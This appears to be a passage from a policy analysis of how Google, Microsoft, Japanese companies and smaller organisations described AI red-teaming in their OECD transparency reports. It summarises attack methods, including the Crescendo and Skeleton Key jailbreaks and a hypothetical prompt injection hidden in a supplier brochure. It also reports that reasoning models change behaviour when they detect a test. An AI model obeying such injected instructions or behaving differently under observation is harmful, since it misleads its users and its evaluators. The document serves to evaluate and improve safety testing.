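Google told the OECD only that this work informs how it reduces the risk. In testimony to the US Congress in December 2025, Google (2025) said that an internal team constantly attacks Gemini, its main family of AI models, and that Google trained Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios containing injections that the automated attacker had produced. This is the kind of step from finding a problem to fixing it that the OECD asks about in 2b. Google added that it doesn't rely on training alone, so it also needs checks on inputs and outputs and limits on the wider system.

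Google says on its undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* that automated red-teaming has "significantly" improved Gemini's protection against these attacks when the model uses tools. It gives no figure with the claim, so readers can't tell what share of attacks Gemini now resists.

### Who tested Gemini 1.5

Google's answer to question 1f, on outside expertise, is its best. Several outside groups, including subject experts and a government body, tested Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, using methods they designed themselves. Some worked on the tests full-time and others for one or two days a week. Some attacked the model by hand and described what they saw, while others built automated tests and reported numbers.

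Because these groups are free to design their own tests, they fit the code's word "independent" better than anything Anthropic or OpenAI described to the OECD. Outsiders who are given a list of tasks will mostly find problems that the developer has already thought of. The government body was probably Britain's AI Safety Institute, since Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given it earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

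Readers can't work out the total testing effort from the working hours Google gives, because it doesn't say how many weeks the tests lasted or how many groups took part. They can't work it out for OpenAI either, because it gave the number of testers but not their hours. Google says the groups reported their results to its internal team and governance bodies, but not whether they could also publish them.

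Google is much less definite about outside testing for severe risks. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In 1b, Google says it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs another opinion on how close a model is to one of these levels. Google can therefore cite outside tests of Gemini 1.5 without committing to any for the most dangerous capabilities of its next model.

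Some flexibility is reasonable, since few outsiders can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and a weak model may not need their attention. But Google could have promised to call in outsiders whenever a model crosses the "alert threshold" already included in its early-warning evaluations. That threshold is meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

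Google also uses "external red-teaming" for a much wider set of activities:

- live hacking events, such as the DEF CON conference and Google's own Escal8;
- research grants;
- public challenges, such as Adversarial Nibbler, in which participants looked for blind spots in the safeguards of image generators;
- rewards for people who report flaws, under a programme that has run since 2010 and now explicitly covers AI products.

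A research grant isn't a test, though, and rewards mostly attract people to products that are already public. Readers can't tell from any of this how much outside testing a particular model had before its release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

In its answer to question 3a(iii), on published results, Google says that red-teaming results "can be found in technical reports and model cards". The answer does not include any results.

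Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On 9 April, nine days before Google's report appeared, Fortune reported that the model still had no model card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that Google had pledged to produce such documentation, first to the White House and then by agreeing to follow the G7 code. Google's spokesperson did not address whether the British or American government institute had tested the model.

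Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, at about the time it filed its report with the OECD. Its answer in the report may therefore have been accurate for that model by then, but people had already been using the model for about three weeks.

Google tells the OECD that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly", with Gemini 1.5 as its example, but it doesn't commit to a publication date. Asked how its reports reflect significant new releases, Google points to its annual report on responsible AI. A business deciding in March whether to build on a new model can't wait for next February's report. A card is most useful on the day of release, but the code sets no deadline, so a late card doesn't clearly breach it.

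### Who tests what at Microsoft

Microsoft makes nearly the same distinction as Google in different words. It uses red-teaming mainly to identify risks and "systematic measurement" to evaluate them. Microsoft says its red teams' findings help it decide what to measure and mitigate next.

Microsoft divides red-teaming by risk. Its AI Red Team, founded in 2018 to look for security flaws, now covers other harms too and tests the models and products Microsoft designates as high-risk. Product teams generally red-team everything else themselves, with tools and guidance from the experts, and Microsoft reviews their work before launch. The AI Red Team also retests some products after release, for instance around an election or when a new kind of attack appears.

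This is the clearest division of labour any of the four companies described, and it uses scarce experts sensibly. But Microsoft has to judge a product's risk before the experts get involved. If it wrongly classes a product as ordinary, the people who built the product will also red-team it.

Microsoft calls its AI Red Team "independent" because it operates separately from the product teams. This separation is valuable because testers shouldn't answer to a manager with a launch date to meet. But the testers are still Microsoft employees, so their work doesn't count as the "independent external testing" that the G7 asks for.

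Under its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft tracks three capabilities of its most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. A model with a high or critical risk in any of them needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

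### PyRIT, the tool that multiplies attacks

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft automated part of its AI Red Team's work because fully manual testing had become impractical. Models had gained new abilities, images and sound had opened new routes for attack, and agents with access to other software could do more damage. Microsoft was also building many more products that needed testing.

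Microsoft's red team developed PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which the company released to the public in February 2024. A tester writes the first attacks, and PyRIT produces variations and scores the model's replies with content filters. In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications, so that customers could test their own products.

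Outsiders can learn more from the released tool than from a paragraph about "automated red-teaming", because they can read the code and run it. The scoring needs some caution, however. If a similar content filter also protects the product, the test may miss the same failures as the product's filter. Microsoft doesn't tell the OECD whether it uses the same filters for scoring and for protecting its products.

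### A simulated attacker and an AI judge

Microsoft's explanation of how it measures risks is the most instructive part of its report. The automated pipeline has three components:

1. The AI system or model that Microsoft wants to test.
2. A second AI model, which plays a hostile user and holds conversations with the first.
3. A third AI model, which judges each conversation according to instructions from human experts.

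Microsoft compares the judge's labels with human labels and adjusts the instructions where they differ. It then calculates how often each kind of harm occurred and uses the results to guide its fixes.

The comparison with human labels matters because a judge that is usually right can still greatly overstate the failure rate. Suppose the school chatbot from the earlier example has 1,000 conversations with a simulated pupil and gives away the full solution in 20 of them, a true failure rate of 2%. The judge catches 18 of these but also wrongly flags 3% of the 980 harmless conversations, or about 29. The company would record 47 failures, or 4.7%, more than twice the true rate.

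If the developers then fixed half the problem, leaving ten real failures, the judge would catch nine and wrongly flag about 30 harmless conversations. The recorded rate would fall only from 4.7% to 3.9%, making the fix look much less effective than it was. Microsoft doesn't report how often its judges' verdicts match people's, which readers would need to know before relying on the results.

In 2024 Microsoft extended the pipeline to election information and to protected material such as song lyrics, news and code. It also added audio, which it tests by transcribing the speech and checking the text. This works for hateful statements, but a transcript doesn't capture how the voice sounds. The method would probably have missed GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, which OpenAI's testers discovered by listening.

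### The limits that Microsoft admits

The OECD asks in question 1e which risk metrics a company uses and "with what caveats". Google describes its benchmarks but gives no caveats. Microsoft cautions that scientifically valid ways to evaluate generative AI are at an early stage, that many popular benchmarks translate poorly to real use, and that benchmarks cover fewer languages than the models do.

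Microsoft has since published stronger warnings. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company says its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI to judge another, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about whether a system is safe. Other Microsoft researchers found that reasoning models change their behaviour when they detect a test, and comply more often with harmful requests that seem hypothetical or free of consequences. Tests with simulated attackers may therefore give a misleading picture of how models behave with real users.

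Both findings bear directly on the pipeline Microsoft described to the OECD. They are a good reason not to treat a low failure rate as proof of safety, though the pipeline is still useful because a flawed measurement can reveal a large change. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing the findings.

### What the extra pages contain

Microsoft's report is about six times as long as Anthropic's, but it doesn't contain six times as much about red-teaming. Some of the length is repetition, since Microsoft prints one introductory paragraph twice in 1a and its answer to 2b consists almost entirely of passages from 1b.

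The copying in 2b matters because the OECD asks there how testing leads to action, and most of Microsoft's answer is about how it improved the tests. Microsoft gives a better answer under 2h. When an outsider reports a serious flaw, the product team fixes it and Microsoft's security response centre checks the fix, with the person who reported it where feasible. Microsoft says it also sorts and fixes flaws that staff report, but it doesn't mention checking those fixes.

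Both companies also seem to have reused material from their annual reports. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) covers the same year's work, uses the same scheme of mapping, measuring and managing risks, and describes the same extension of testing to images and sound. Google's reuse is easier to trace, because its phrase "multi-layered red-teaming" and its sentence about policies on "design, safety, and prohibited uses" both appear in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published in February of that year. Several of Google's links lead to specific pages of that report, so they are easier to follow than Anthropic's, which lead to the top of a long web page.

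Google begins its answer to 2b by saying that it rigorously tests its models "at every layer of the stack" with "world class" experts. Almost the same sentences appear on its *Responsibility & Safety* page, although it's unclear which came first. Reusing accurate text saves work and keeps a company's statements consistent, but it's a problem when the text doesn't answer the new question. These sentences are promotional and don't explain what Google does when a test fails.

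In their answers about testing, neither Google nor Microsoft gives a failure rate or an example of a flaw found and fixed in a named product. Microsoft does report that PyRIT has over 2,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but not how often its attacks succeed. Google reports that it has published more than 300 papers on responsible AI.

Microsoft comes closest to reporting a finding in its answer to 2a, where it names two attack methods that its own experts discovered, Crescendo and Skeleton Key. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually leads a model towards a forbidden answer. Skeleton Key persuades a model to add a warning to harmful content instead of refusing to produce it, and Microsoft links to an account of this method. Publishing such methods helps other developers test for them, but it doesn't show how well Microsoft's own products resisted them.

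### Google's and Microsoft's marks on the eight elements

The marks rest mainly on Sections 1 and 2 of each report, where the OECD asks about testing.

| Element | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testing | Concrete: two named teams with different jobs | Concrete: a central team for high-risk systems, product teams for the rest |
| 2. Independent external testing | Concrete: outside groups designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5 | General: outside experts help, but no evaluator, model or date |
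| 3. Several methods | Concrete: evaluations, and red-teaming by people and AI | Concrete: manual and automated red-teaming, and measurement |
| 4. Several checkpoints | Concrete: staff, then trusted testers, then a few users, with tests after launch | Concrete: before release, and afterwards around events such as elections |
| 5. Secure environments | General: "appropriately secured environments" on Google's infrastructure | Concrete: virtual machines where possible, and restricted access to results |
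| 6. Listed risks | Concrete, in part: four of the seven areas | Concrete, in part: six of the seven areas |
| 7. Documentation and mitigation | Concrete, in part: a named council reviews results, but no steps from finding to fix | Concrete: review before launch, and a rule for pausing |
| 8. Published results | Linked only: model cards and technical reports | Linked only: two attack methods, with a link to details |

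Microsoft does better on secure environments. It uses virtual machines "whenever possible", though it doesn't say what it does otherwise. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that isolates a program from the real computer, so it can limit the damage if a model misbehaves during a test. Anthropic and OpenAI described who could access their tests but not how they would contain the model.

Google does better than Microsoft on outside testing, though it wrote about half as much. Many of the experts Microsoft describes in 1f wrote test questions, helped with translation or advised on how to define a risk. That work is useful for Microsoft's own tests, but it differs from having an outsider test the model and reach a separate conclusion. Microsoft also says that outside experts take part in evaluations of its most capable models, "as appropriate".

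In the sixth row, Google lists self-proliferation, cyberattacks, harm to children and persuasion among the risks it tests for, but surprisingly doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons. It may well test for them, since its Frontier Safety Framework covers severe misuse, but a reader couldn't tell that from the report alone.

### What Microsoft added in 2026

The OECD lists a second report from each company, both published on 2 October 2026. Google's report covers the second quarter and Microsoft's covers the third. Both companies answered version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which Microsoft helped develop. Their annual reports for 2026 also add to what they disclosed in 2025.

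Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that makes the final decision on a model and approves its release. In 2025, Google was less clear about who could block a release, telling the OECD only that the decisions of its Responsibility and Safety Council "inform releases".

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* has more about red-teaming, including some of the numbers missing from its first report to the OECD. The AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. If each operation covered one of these, the AI Red Team tested about 4% of them. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one operation may cover several products, but it suggests that product teams do most of the red-teaming.

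Microsoft's 2025 report is also more specific about outside testers. The company worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risks and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has agreements with the American and British government institutes for testing its models. These details would have earned Microsoft a concrete mark for outside testing.

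The annual report also describes Microsoft's tests of its image generator, MAI-Image-1. Hostile requests produced some harmful pictures when the filters were off, and a smaller set of mostly ambiguous cases remained when they were on. The testers then noticed that the model might draw children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to a request for people on a trampoline. Microsoft made its filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

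This is a good account of a problem, a fix and the fix's drawback, and it would have answered 2b much better than Microsoft's 2025 answer did. It still lacks numbers. For the next model, MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 pictures and judged "only a very small number" potentially harmful. That phrase could describe two pictures (about 0.1%) or 40 (about 2%).

### The External Red Team Alliance

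In July 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), through which it funds research on AI safety and security at 18 university laboratories on six continents. Through EXTRA, Microsoft is also building a network of specialists to red-team in areas where its own staff lack expertise, such as a particular language, region or type of attack.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the post that announced the alliance, argues that no internal team can supply all the knowledge that testing now requires. This seems right, since an English-speaking tester in Seattle may not recognise a slur in Tamil or know which rumour could start a riot in a particular city. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, an Indian university, says in the post that such partnerships draw attention to local risks in places with fewer resources.

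Microsoft's gifts to universities come without conditions, and the company says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products. This protects the researchers' independence, although a laboratory hoping for another gift might still hesitate to embarrass Microsoft. The gifts pay for research in general, so they don't show that any of the 18 laboratories has tested a Microsoft model.

The network of specialists is closer to what the G7 asks for, because its members would attack Microsoft's systems directly. Microsoft doesn't say in its announcement how many specialists it wants, what access they will have, or whether they may publish what they find. It has been open about outsiders' attacks before. In an earlier public contest, more than 800 people tried to plant hostile instructions in a simulated email assistant, and Microsoft released the resulting 200,000-plus attacks for other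 researchers to use.

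## Japanese companies, business software firms and small organisations

Of the 25 reports in the first round, 21 came from organisations other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The largest group of these is nine Japanese companies. Their reports run from 10 pages (ABEJA) to 18 (Hitachi and NEC), according to Bogen and colleagues. Most of the nine sell mainly to other businesses, and at least three build some of their products on models that another company trained. A company that uses another company's model can't red-team in the same way as OpenAI, and it has fewer ways to fix the problems it finds.

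### Attacking a product built on someone else's model

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, Hitachi (2025) says under question 1c that it has no large language model of its own and therefore doesn't have third parties assess one. When it builds an AI system, an organisation independent of the development process checks the system's quality, and the customer runs acceptance tests.

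A company that rents a model through an API sends text to the model and gets text back. The company can red-team its own finished product as thoroughly as it likes, but it can't look inside the model or retrain the model to fix a fault.

| Task | Company that trains the model | Company that rents it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the finished product | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model without its safeguards | Yes | Only if the supplier allows it |
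| Inspect the weights and training data | Yes | No |
| Retrain the model after a failure | Yes | Rarely, and within the supplier's limits |
| Change the product's instructions, filters and permissions | Yes | Yes |
| Know when the model changes | Yes | Only if the supplier announces it |

Suppose an engineering firm buys an assistant that answers staff questions from internal documents. Such products often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the documents and passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. A tester logs in as a trainee and asks what the finance director earned last year, and the assistant finds the payroll file and gives her the figure.

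The fault here is in the permissions, not the model, because a trainee shouldn't be able to search that file. The model's developer could not have found this problem, since it has never seen the firm's documents. The company that built the assistant can fix it by limiting each search to files the user is allowed to open. NTT (2025) describes a control of this kind, which restricts who can use its RAG systems and which reference documents they can reach.

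The tester then tries an indirect prompt injection. She hides a sentence in a supplier's brochure that tells the assistant to recommend that supplier, and the assistant follows the instruction. This time the weakness is partly in the model. Google could train Gemini to resist such attacks, but the company that built the assistant has to work around them by filtering documents, requiring a person to approve purchases, or switching to another model. It can also report the flaw to Google, but it can't make Google fix it, and other products that use Gemini may remain exposed.

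Hitachi has good reason to leave some tests to its suppliers. It would make little sense for every company that uses a supplier's model to hire chemists to test whether it can help with nerve agents. But the lack of an in-house model is a weak reason not to red-team the product. Acceptance tests, which check whether a system does what the customer ordered, don't replace a red team's attempts to provoke unintended behaviour. Hitachi doesn't mention red-teaming, although its quality checks may include something like it.

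Companies that rent models can also choose which ones they accept. Rakuten (2025) says it adopts outside models only if they meet its security requirements, and runs security tests before it releases an AI system. Both measures are sensible, but a supplier can update a model after the product is on sale, and Rakuten doesn't say whether it repeats its tests when that happens.

Many companies both rent models and train their own. Rakuten has released its own language models, KDDI owns the model developer ELYZA, and Preferred Networks, SoftBank and ABEJA all describe training language models. NTT is harder to classify because it says its systems use existing foundation models, which it doesn't currently train further, but also describes how it cleans the data for "the LLMs we provide" and its research into lightweight Japanese models. When a company does both, its answer to 1c is much more useful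 if the company specifies which products the answer covers.

NTT does this in part. It "seeks" third-party red-teaming for language models that the general public uses, while its own staff check the function and operation of RAG systems for particular organisations. Testing products more when they have more users is reasonable, but the payroll example shows that a system with 200 users can also leak something serious, and a functional check might not reveal it. NTT doesn't name any outside tester, and the word "seeks" leaves it unclear whether a model that nobody has tested can go on sale.

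### Fujitsu's scanner

Of the Japanese companies, Fujitsu gives the most specific answer to 1c. Fujitsu (2025) uses an "LLM Vulnerability Scanner", a program that automatically attacks a language model and checks how well it resists. The scanner covers more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities and is part of a set of security tools that Fujitsu developed with Ben-Gurion University in Israel. A second tool, the LLM Guardrail, blocks attacks and checks that the model doesn't produce harmful content in scenarios modelled on real use. Fujitsu runs the scanner before deployment and keeps using it afterwards to monitor for risks.

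Fujitsu's disclosure is better in one respect than that of Microsoft, a much larger developer. Microsoft named its automated tool, PyRIT, but did not say how many attacks it tries. In a few sentences, Fujitsu identified its tool and a partner, gave the number of attacks, and described two stages of testing.

Fujitsu's figure of 7,700 describes the size of the test, not its result. If a model resisted 99% of 7,700 attacks, 77 would still work, and one of those might be enough to extract a customer's data. Fujitsu doesn't say how many attacks usually succeed, or how many a product may fail and still go on sale. It also doesn't explain how it counts vulnerabilities, so the 7,700 could be different weaknesses or many wordings of a few dozen.

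The scanner looks for known weaknesses, so it is also closer to an evaluation than to open-ended red-teaming. Fujitsu mentions "attack simulations such as red teaming", but it doesn't say whether people or programs carry them out. If the scanner and the guardrail draw on the same list of weaknesses, the guardrail will do well against the scanner but perhaps much worse against an attacker with a new idea.

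In its answer to 2b, on how testing leads to action, Fujitsu describes risk assessments that recommend a fairness tool for projects where bias is a concern. This is useful for a system that screens job applicants, but the answer doesn't cover what happens when the scanner finds a vulnerability. Under 2c, on secure environments, Fujitsu again describes fairness tests, which it runs in an environment dedicated to one customer.

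On outside expertise (1f), Fujitsu says it draws on experts "such as AISI", presumably Japan's AI Safety Institute, to identify and assess risks. It doesn't say the institute has tested a Fujitsu model. Ben-Gurion University helped develop the tools, but that isn't the same as testing Fujitsu's products and reporting on them independently.

### From attack to retraining at SoftBank

SoftBank says less than Fujitsu about its tools but more about how it uses the results. SoftBank (2025) combines manual attacks with automated benchmarks for harmful content, bias and privacy breaches. It prepares a fixed set of hostile questions for each risk category and analyses the model's answers. Where the model does badly, SoftBank does more red-teaming and creates new training data, which a safety team then uses to train the model.

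This is the kind of procedure the OECD asks about in 2b, and it depends on SoftBank being able to retrain the model. A model retrained on a fixed set of questions can learn to handle those questions without becoming safer in general. Suppose a model fails 50 of 500 questions, and the team trains it on good answers to those 50. It may pass nearly all 500 the next time and still fail when a user rewords them. The usual remedy is to keep some questions out of training and to write new ones regularly. SoftBank's further red-teaming may serve this purpose, but SoftBank doesn't say whether it keeps any questions out of training.

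SoftBank also doesn't say how often it uses this procedure. It mentions "projects involving AI red-teaming", so presumably some projects don't involve it, but it doesn't say which. Every commercial service has to pass quality assurance. SoftBank says it won't release one that falls short of the standard, but it doesn't describe the standard.

Elsewhere in its report, SoftBank mentions a "Red Team" of white-hat hackers who test the security of the company's internal systems by attacking them, much as SpecterOps does for OpenAI. Their work is therefore not evidence about SoftBank's models.

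In its answer to 3a(iii), on published results, SoftBank copied three items from the OECD's list of what public documents might contain: the results of safety evaluations, the model's abilities and limits, and other technical documentation. It left out red-teaming results, although it may count these under safety evaluations.

### What NEC means by external

NEC (2025) has separate paragraphs in 1c for red-teaming and independent external testing, but the details match the code less closely than this structure suggests. Under "red teaming", NEC requires or recommends, depending on the security level, that developers use vulnerability diagnostics or penetration tests from its internal security teams. A penetration test, which simulates a break-in, can show whether an intruder could steal a chatbot's records, but a standard one wouldn't show whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

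Before a product ships, NEC uses scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The scores are concrete, and customers' security staff will know how to read them. CVSS works well for a flaw that exposes a database, but it was not designed to rate insulting output or unequal treatment of job applicants, so NEC needs other measures for those. To detect bias, it inspects AI products at shipment using an internal dataset.

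On independent external testing, NEC says that specialists "in-house" or in other NEC group companies can run the penetration test, as long as they are separate from the project. Like Microsoft's "independent" AI Red Team, these testers work for the same group, so their work isn't the external testing that the code asks for.

Two of NEC's other answers are better evidence of outside testing than its answer to 1c. In 1f, NEC says that outsiders carry out security assessments of its generative AI, and in 2b that it shares the risks they identify with the teams that develop and sell the models. It doesn't name the outsiders or say what they found.

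NEC is also more specific than Anthropic or OpenAI about secure environments. It blocks outside network connections during evaluations and requires users to authenticate themselves. Blocking connections limits what a model could do if it misbehaved. Most of the other Japanese companies say only that they test outside the live system. That protects customers from a failed test, but a separate test system may still be connected to the internet. SoftBank adds that it mainly uses dummy data, so a leak during a test would expose little real data.

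### Three descriptions of red-teaming in one report

Preferred Networks (2025), which develops a Japanese language model called PLaMo, refers to red-teaming in four of its answers:

- In 1c, it is "considering" red-teaming for its language model products.
- In 1f, an outside organisation "will" do the red-teaming.
- In 2e, on intellectual property, it does red-teaming "as necessary".
- In 2h, on vulnerabilities, it does red-teaming and third-party evaluations of products "as necessary" before release.

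Customers can't tell from the report whether anyone had red-teamed PLaMo by April 2025. The answer to 1c suggests that nobody had done so systematically, although the company had already launched PLaMo as a product. The answers could all be true, since the company may already have red-teamed other products and have been planning to bring in outsiders for PLaMo. Different employees may also have written them.

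Preferred Networks deserves some credit for writing "considering" when it could have written that it "takes a comprehensive approach to testing". It is similarly open about its other plans, and names two datasets it intends to use, AnswerCarefully and BBQ (which tests for bias in answers to questions). It also plans to use a list of the ten main security risks for language model applications, published by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Readers can look up all three to see what the tests would cover. The company hasn't filed a second report, so the OECD's site doesn't show whether these plans became practice.

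### Expert panels and planning reviews

Question 1c is about whether a system is fit to leave development, but KDDI (2025) answers it by describing a review from the planning phase. A project team completes a checklist of AI risks, and internal auditors interview the team about its answers. When necessary, KDDI also consults an advisory board with outside experts about the use of data.

A planning review can stop a bad idea before anyone has spent money on it. If a telephone company wanted to guess customers' health from their calls, an auditor with a checklist should object long before a red team could. But a planning review can't show how the finished system will behave. KDDI says elsewhere that it tests systems in an isolated environment before launch and that its checklist gives examples of test methods for each item, but it includes none of these examples in the report. KDDI describes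 how ELYZA removes harmful material from training data, but doesn't say whether anyone attacks ELYZA's models afterwards.

ABEJA, a medium-sized AI company that has published a language model, also consulted an advisory council of outside experts before development (ABEJA, 2025). It looks for accepted test methods in the research literature, tests every system before release, and releases only those that pass. It follows similar steps after large-scale additional training, and may retrain a model that does badly. The procedure is clear, but ABEJA doesn't name any of its tests, so readers can't tell whether they include red-teaming.

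In the part of 1e about the limits of metrics, ABEJA says briefly that its measures, especially the numerical ones, don't capture the precise size of a risk. This is correct, and easy to forget when a report has a lot of numbers in it. Google offered no caveats in this part of its answer.

Four of the nine companies (ABEJA, Hitachi, KDDI and SoftBank) answered the question on outside expertise mainly by describing a committee or advisory panel with outside members, which the OECD's wording allows. Such panels can raise questions that engineers would miss, such as whether a product should exist, but none of the four companies says that its panel members try out the systems.

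Seven of the nine companies say they have no reward scheme for outsiders who report vulnerabilities. NTT, one of the seven, sees potential value in one for large consumer services. The other two, Fujitsu and Rakuten, don't say whether they pay for reports. Fujitsu accepts them from security researchers, and Rakuten has run a disclosure programme since 2023.

### "General" tests at Rakuten

In 1c, Rakuten says that its AI safety and security department conducts "general security and safety-related tests", and that a quality control department adds its own checks before release. This description would fit almost any technology company. Rakuten gives more detail under 2g, on security, where it names the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It registers every vulnerability from development, testing and use in a database, and updates its test methods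 as new attacks become known. It also completed risk assessments for 48 uses of AI between January and March 2025.

Rakuten answered "N/A" to six questions in the first six sections, including questions about how it shares the results of its risk evaluations and about its research on safety. This is strange for a company that publishes language models for anyone to download, though it would be natural for one that only uses a bought-in chatbot. Red-teaming before release matters more for downloadable models than for those that stay on a company's own servers, because the company can't take them back after finding a flaw and users can remove their safeguards. Rakuten may have done this testing, but the report has no information about it.

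### Results that only customers see

None of the nine companies points readers to published red-teaming results. Several say they give test results to their customers. Fujitsu offers an evaluation of the model's vulnerabilities during contract negotiations, in as much detail as the customer requires. NTT reports test results to the customers of its RAG systems. Preferred Networks doesn't disclose results "unless required by contract". NEC reports to each customer but keeps the content, scope and frequency of those reports confidential.

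This is partly sensible for a business product. A bank that buys a chatbot needs to know how it failed with the bank's own documents and filters, and a general system card can't include that information. Publishing the same details would help anyone who wanted to attack the bank. A customer can also ask follow-up questions and refuse to pay.

But the customer isn't always the person at risk. If an employer buys a system that ranks job applicants, only the employer sees the test results. Small customers may also not know what to ask for, which matters when the level of detail they get depends on what they request. Companies could still protect individual customers while publishing totals, such as the number of products they red-teamed in a year and the share with a serious flaw.

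### Marks for the nine Japanese reports

The table uses the same marks as the earlier sections for four of the eight testing elements. A company that describes several tests but never mentions red-teaming is marked "absent" for the third element. Companies that say they share results only with customers are also marked "absent" in the last column.

| Company | 1. Internal testing | 2. Independent external testing | 3. Several methods, with red-teaming | 8. Published results |
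|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Concrete, in part: a named tool, but no testers | General | Concrete | Absent |
| SoftBank | Concrete: a safety team, with results used in training | Absent | Concrete | Absent |
| NEC | Concrete: internal security teams and severity scores | General: unnamed outsiders assess generative AI | Concrete | Absent |
| NTT | Concrete: changes age, gender or race in the input and compares the outputs | General: seeks third-party red teams | Concrete | Absent |
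| Preferred Networks | General | General: planned, or "as necessary" | General | Absent |
| Hitachi | General | General: an unnamed organisation, which may be part of Hitachi | Absent | Absent |
| Rakuten | General | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ABEJA | General | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| KDDI | General | Absent | Absent | Absent |

EMA Lab, University of Tokyo (2025), which interviewed KDDI, NEC, SoftBank and others about their reports, warns auditors, rating agencies and journalists against ranking companies without considering how their businesses differ. The same caution applies to the ratings here. Hitachi and Rakuten are both rated "absent" for red-teaming, but the gap is more serious for Rakuten because it releases its own models.

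The four elements also omit subjects that some of these companies know well. Hitachi has developed AI for controlling industrial plants and helped to write an international technical report on the safety of equipment that AI controls. Physical safety is one of the code's seven risk areas, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly covered it. A red team at an AI laboratory might not know which false sensor reading would make a plant's controller open the wrong valve.

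### Business software firms

Amazon's report is similar in scope to those of the model developers. Amazon (2025) says that it both develops and deploys AI, and that the report concentrates on Nova, its own family of models, which it sells through its cloud service Bedrock. Amazon can retrain Nova after a failed test. Like a company that rents any other model, a business that builds a product on Nova through Bedrock has to test its own product.

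Because Amazon names the models, readers also know what its report doesn't concentrate on. Amazon uses AI across many of its businesses, and a good test of Nova wouldn't show that a warehouse system built on a different model, for example, was safe. Few of the Japanese companies limit the scope of their reports so clearly, which is one reason NTT's answers are hard to interpret.

Salesforce sells software that other companies use to manage their customer relationships. Salesforce (2025) points out that business customers can adapt an AI system and use it in many different settings, and argues that the most effective approach is for developers to assess the harms they can reasonably foresee. This gives developers a fair share of the work, but it leaves some harms untested. A software firm can red-team its sales assistant in a dozen typical set-ups, but it can't foresee that one insurer will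 connect the assistant to medical claims, or that a charity will use it to talk to people in crisis.

Up to three companies may therefore need to test one product: the developer of the model, the firm that turns it into software, and the customer that connects it to real data. Each can find faults that the others can't, but each may assume that another has done the testing. For example, an insurer may believe that the software firm has tested for leaks of medical records, while the software firm believes that only the insurer can run that test. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire asks organisations to state their role, which should make it clearer who tests what, but a company would also need to say which tests it leaves to its suppliers and customers.

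Two firms that train language models and sell them to businesses are closer to the start of that chain. They are AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that reported in March 2025, and Cohere, which filed its first report on the OECD's site in October 2026. They can test a model before their customers build anything on it, so the questions about OpenAI's red-teaming also apply to them. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, is closer to KDDI's position in the chain.

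Report length is a poor indicator of a company's place in this chain. Bogen and colleagues counted 43 pages in TELUS Digital's report, more than in OpenAI's (30) or Amazon's (23), and only Microsoft's was longer.

### The smallest organisations

Three of the first 24 reports came from what Bogen and colleagues class as micro organisations, which under the OECD's usual definition have fewer than ten employees. MGOIT, from Romania, was the first organisation to report, eight days after the questionnaire opened. At 22 pages, its report is more than twice as long as Anthropic's. Data Privacy and AI, from Germany, filed the shortest report, at nine pages. The third was West Lake, an American research and education service. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which also reported, is larger but has even less in common with a frontier laboratory. According to the OECD's list, all four organisations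 except West Lake reported again in 2026.

A small organisation can attack the products it uses, even if it has only six employees and can't reasonably be expected to keep a permanent red team. It may be better at this than the supplier because it knows its own users. Teachers, for example, have heard most of the excuses that pupils will try on a chatbot.

Suppose a school buys the mathematics tutor from the earlier example instead of building it. It could answer 1c like this:

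> We did not build our mathematics tutor and cannot retrain its model. Two teachers spent three hours trying to make it give full solutions and succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts. We changed its instructions and repeated all 40 attempts. One attempt still succeeded, so we reported it to the supplier and told our staff.

The school is invented, but a real school would need about an afternoon to do the same work. The answer gives the number of testers, the hours they spent, and the results before and after a fix. None of the four large American developers gave the OECD all of these facts for any model in 2025.

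## What the reports have in common, where they differ and how they could say more

A school could explain in one paragraph who attacked its chatbot, for how long and with what result. The four large American developers left out some of those facts, though three were specific about much of their testing. The table collects the marks from the sections on each company. Anthropic's marks cover only its report, not the pages it links to.

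| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testing | Linked only | General | Concrete | Concrete |
| 2. Independent external testing | Linked only | Concrete | Concrete | General |
| 3. Several methods | Linked only | Concrete | Concrete | Concrete |
| 4. Several checkpoints | Linked only | Concrete | Concrete | Concrete |
| 5. Secure environments | Linked only | Concrete, in part | General | Concrete |
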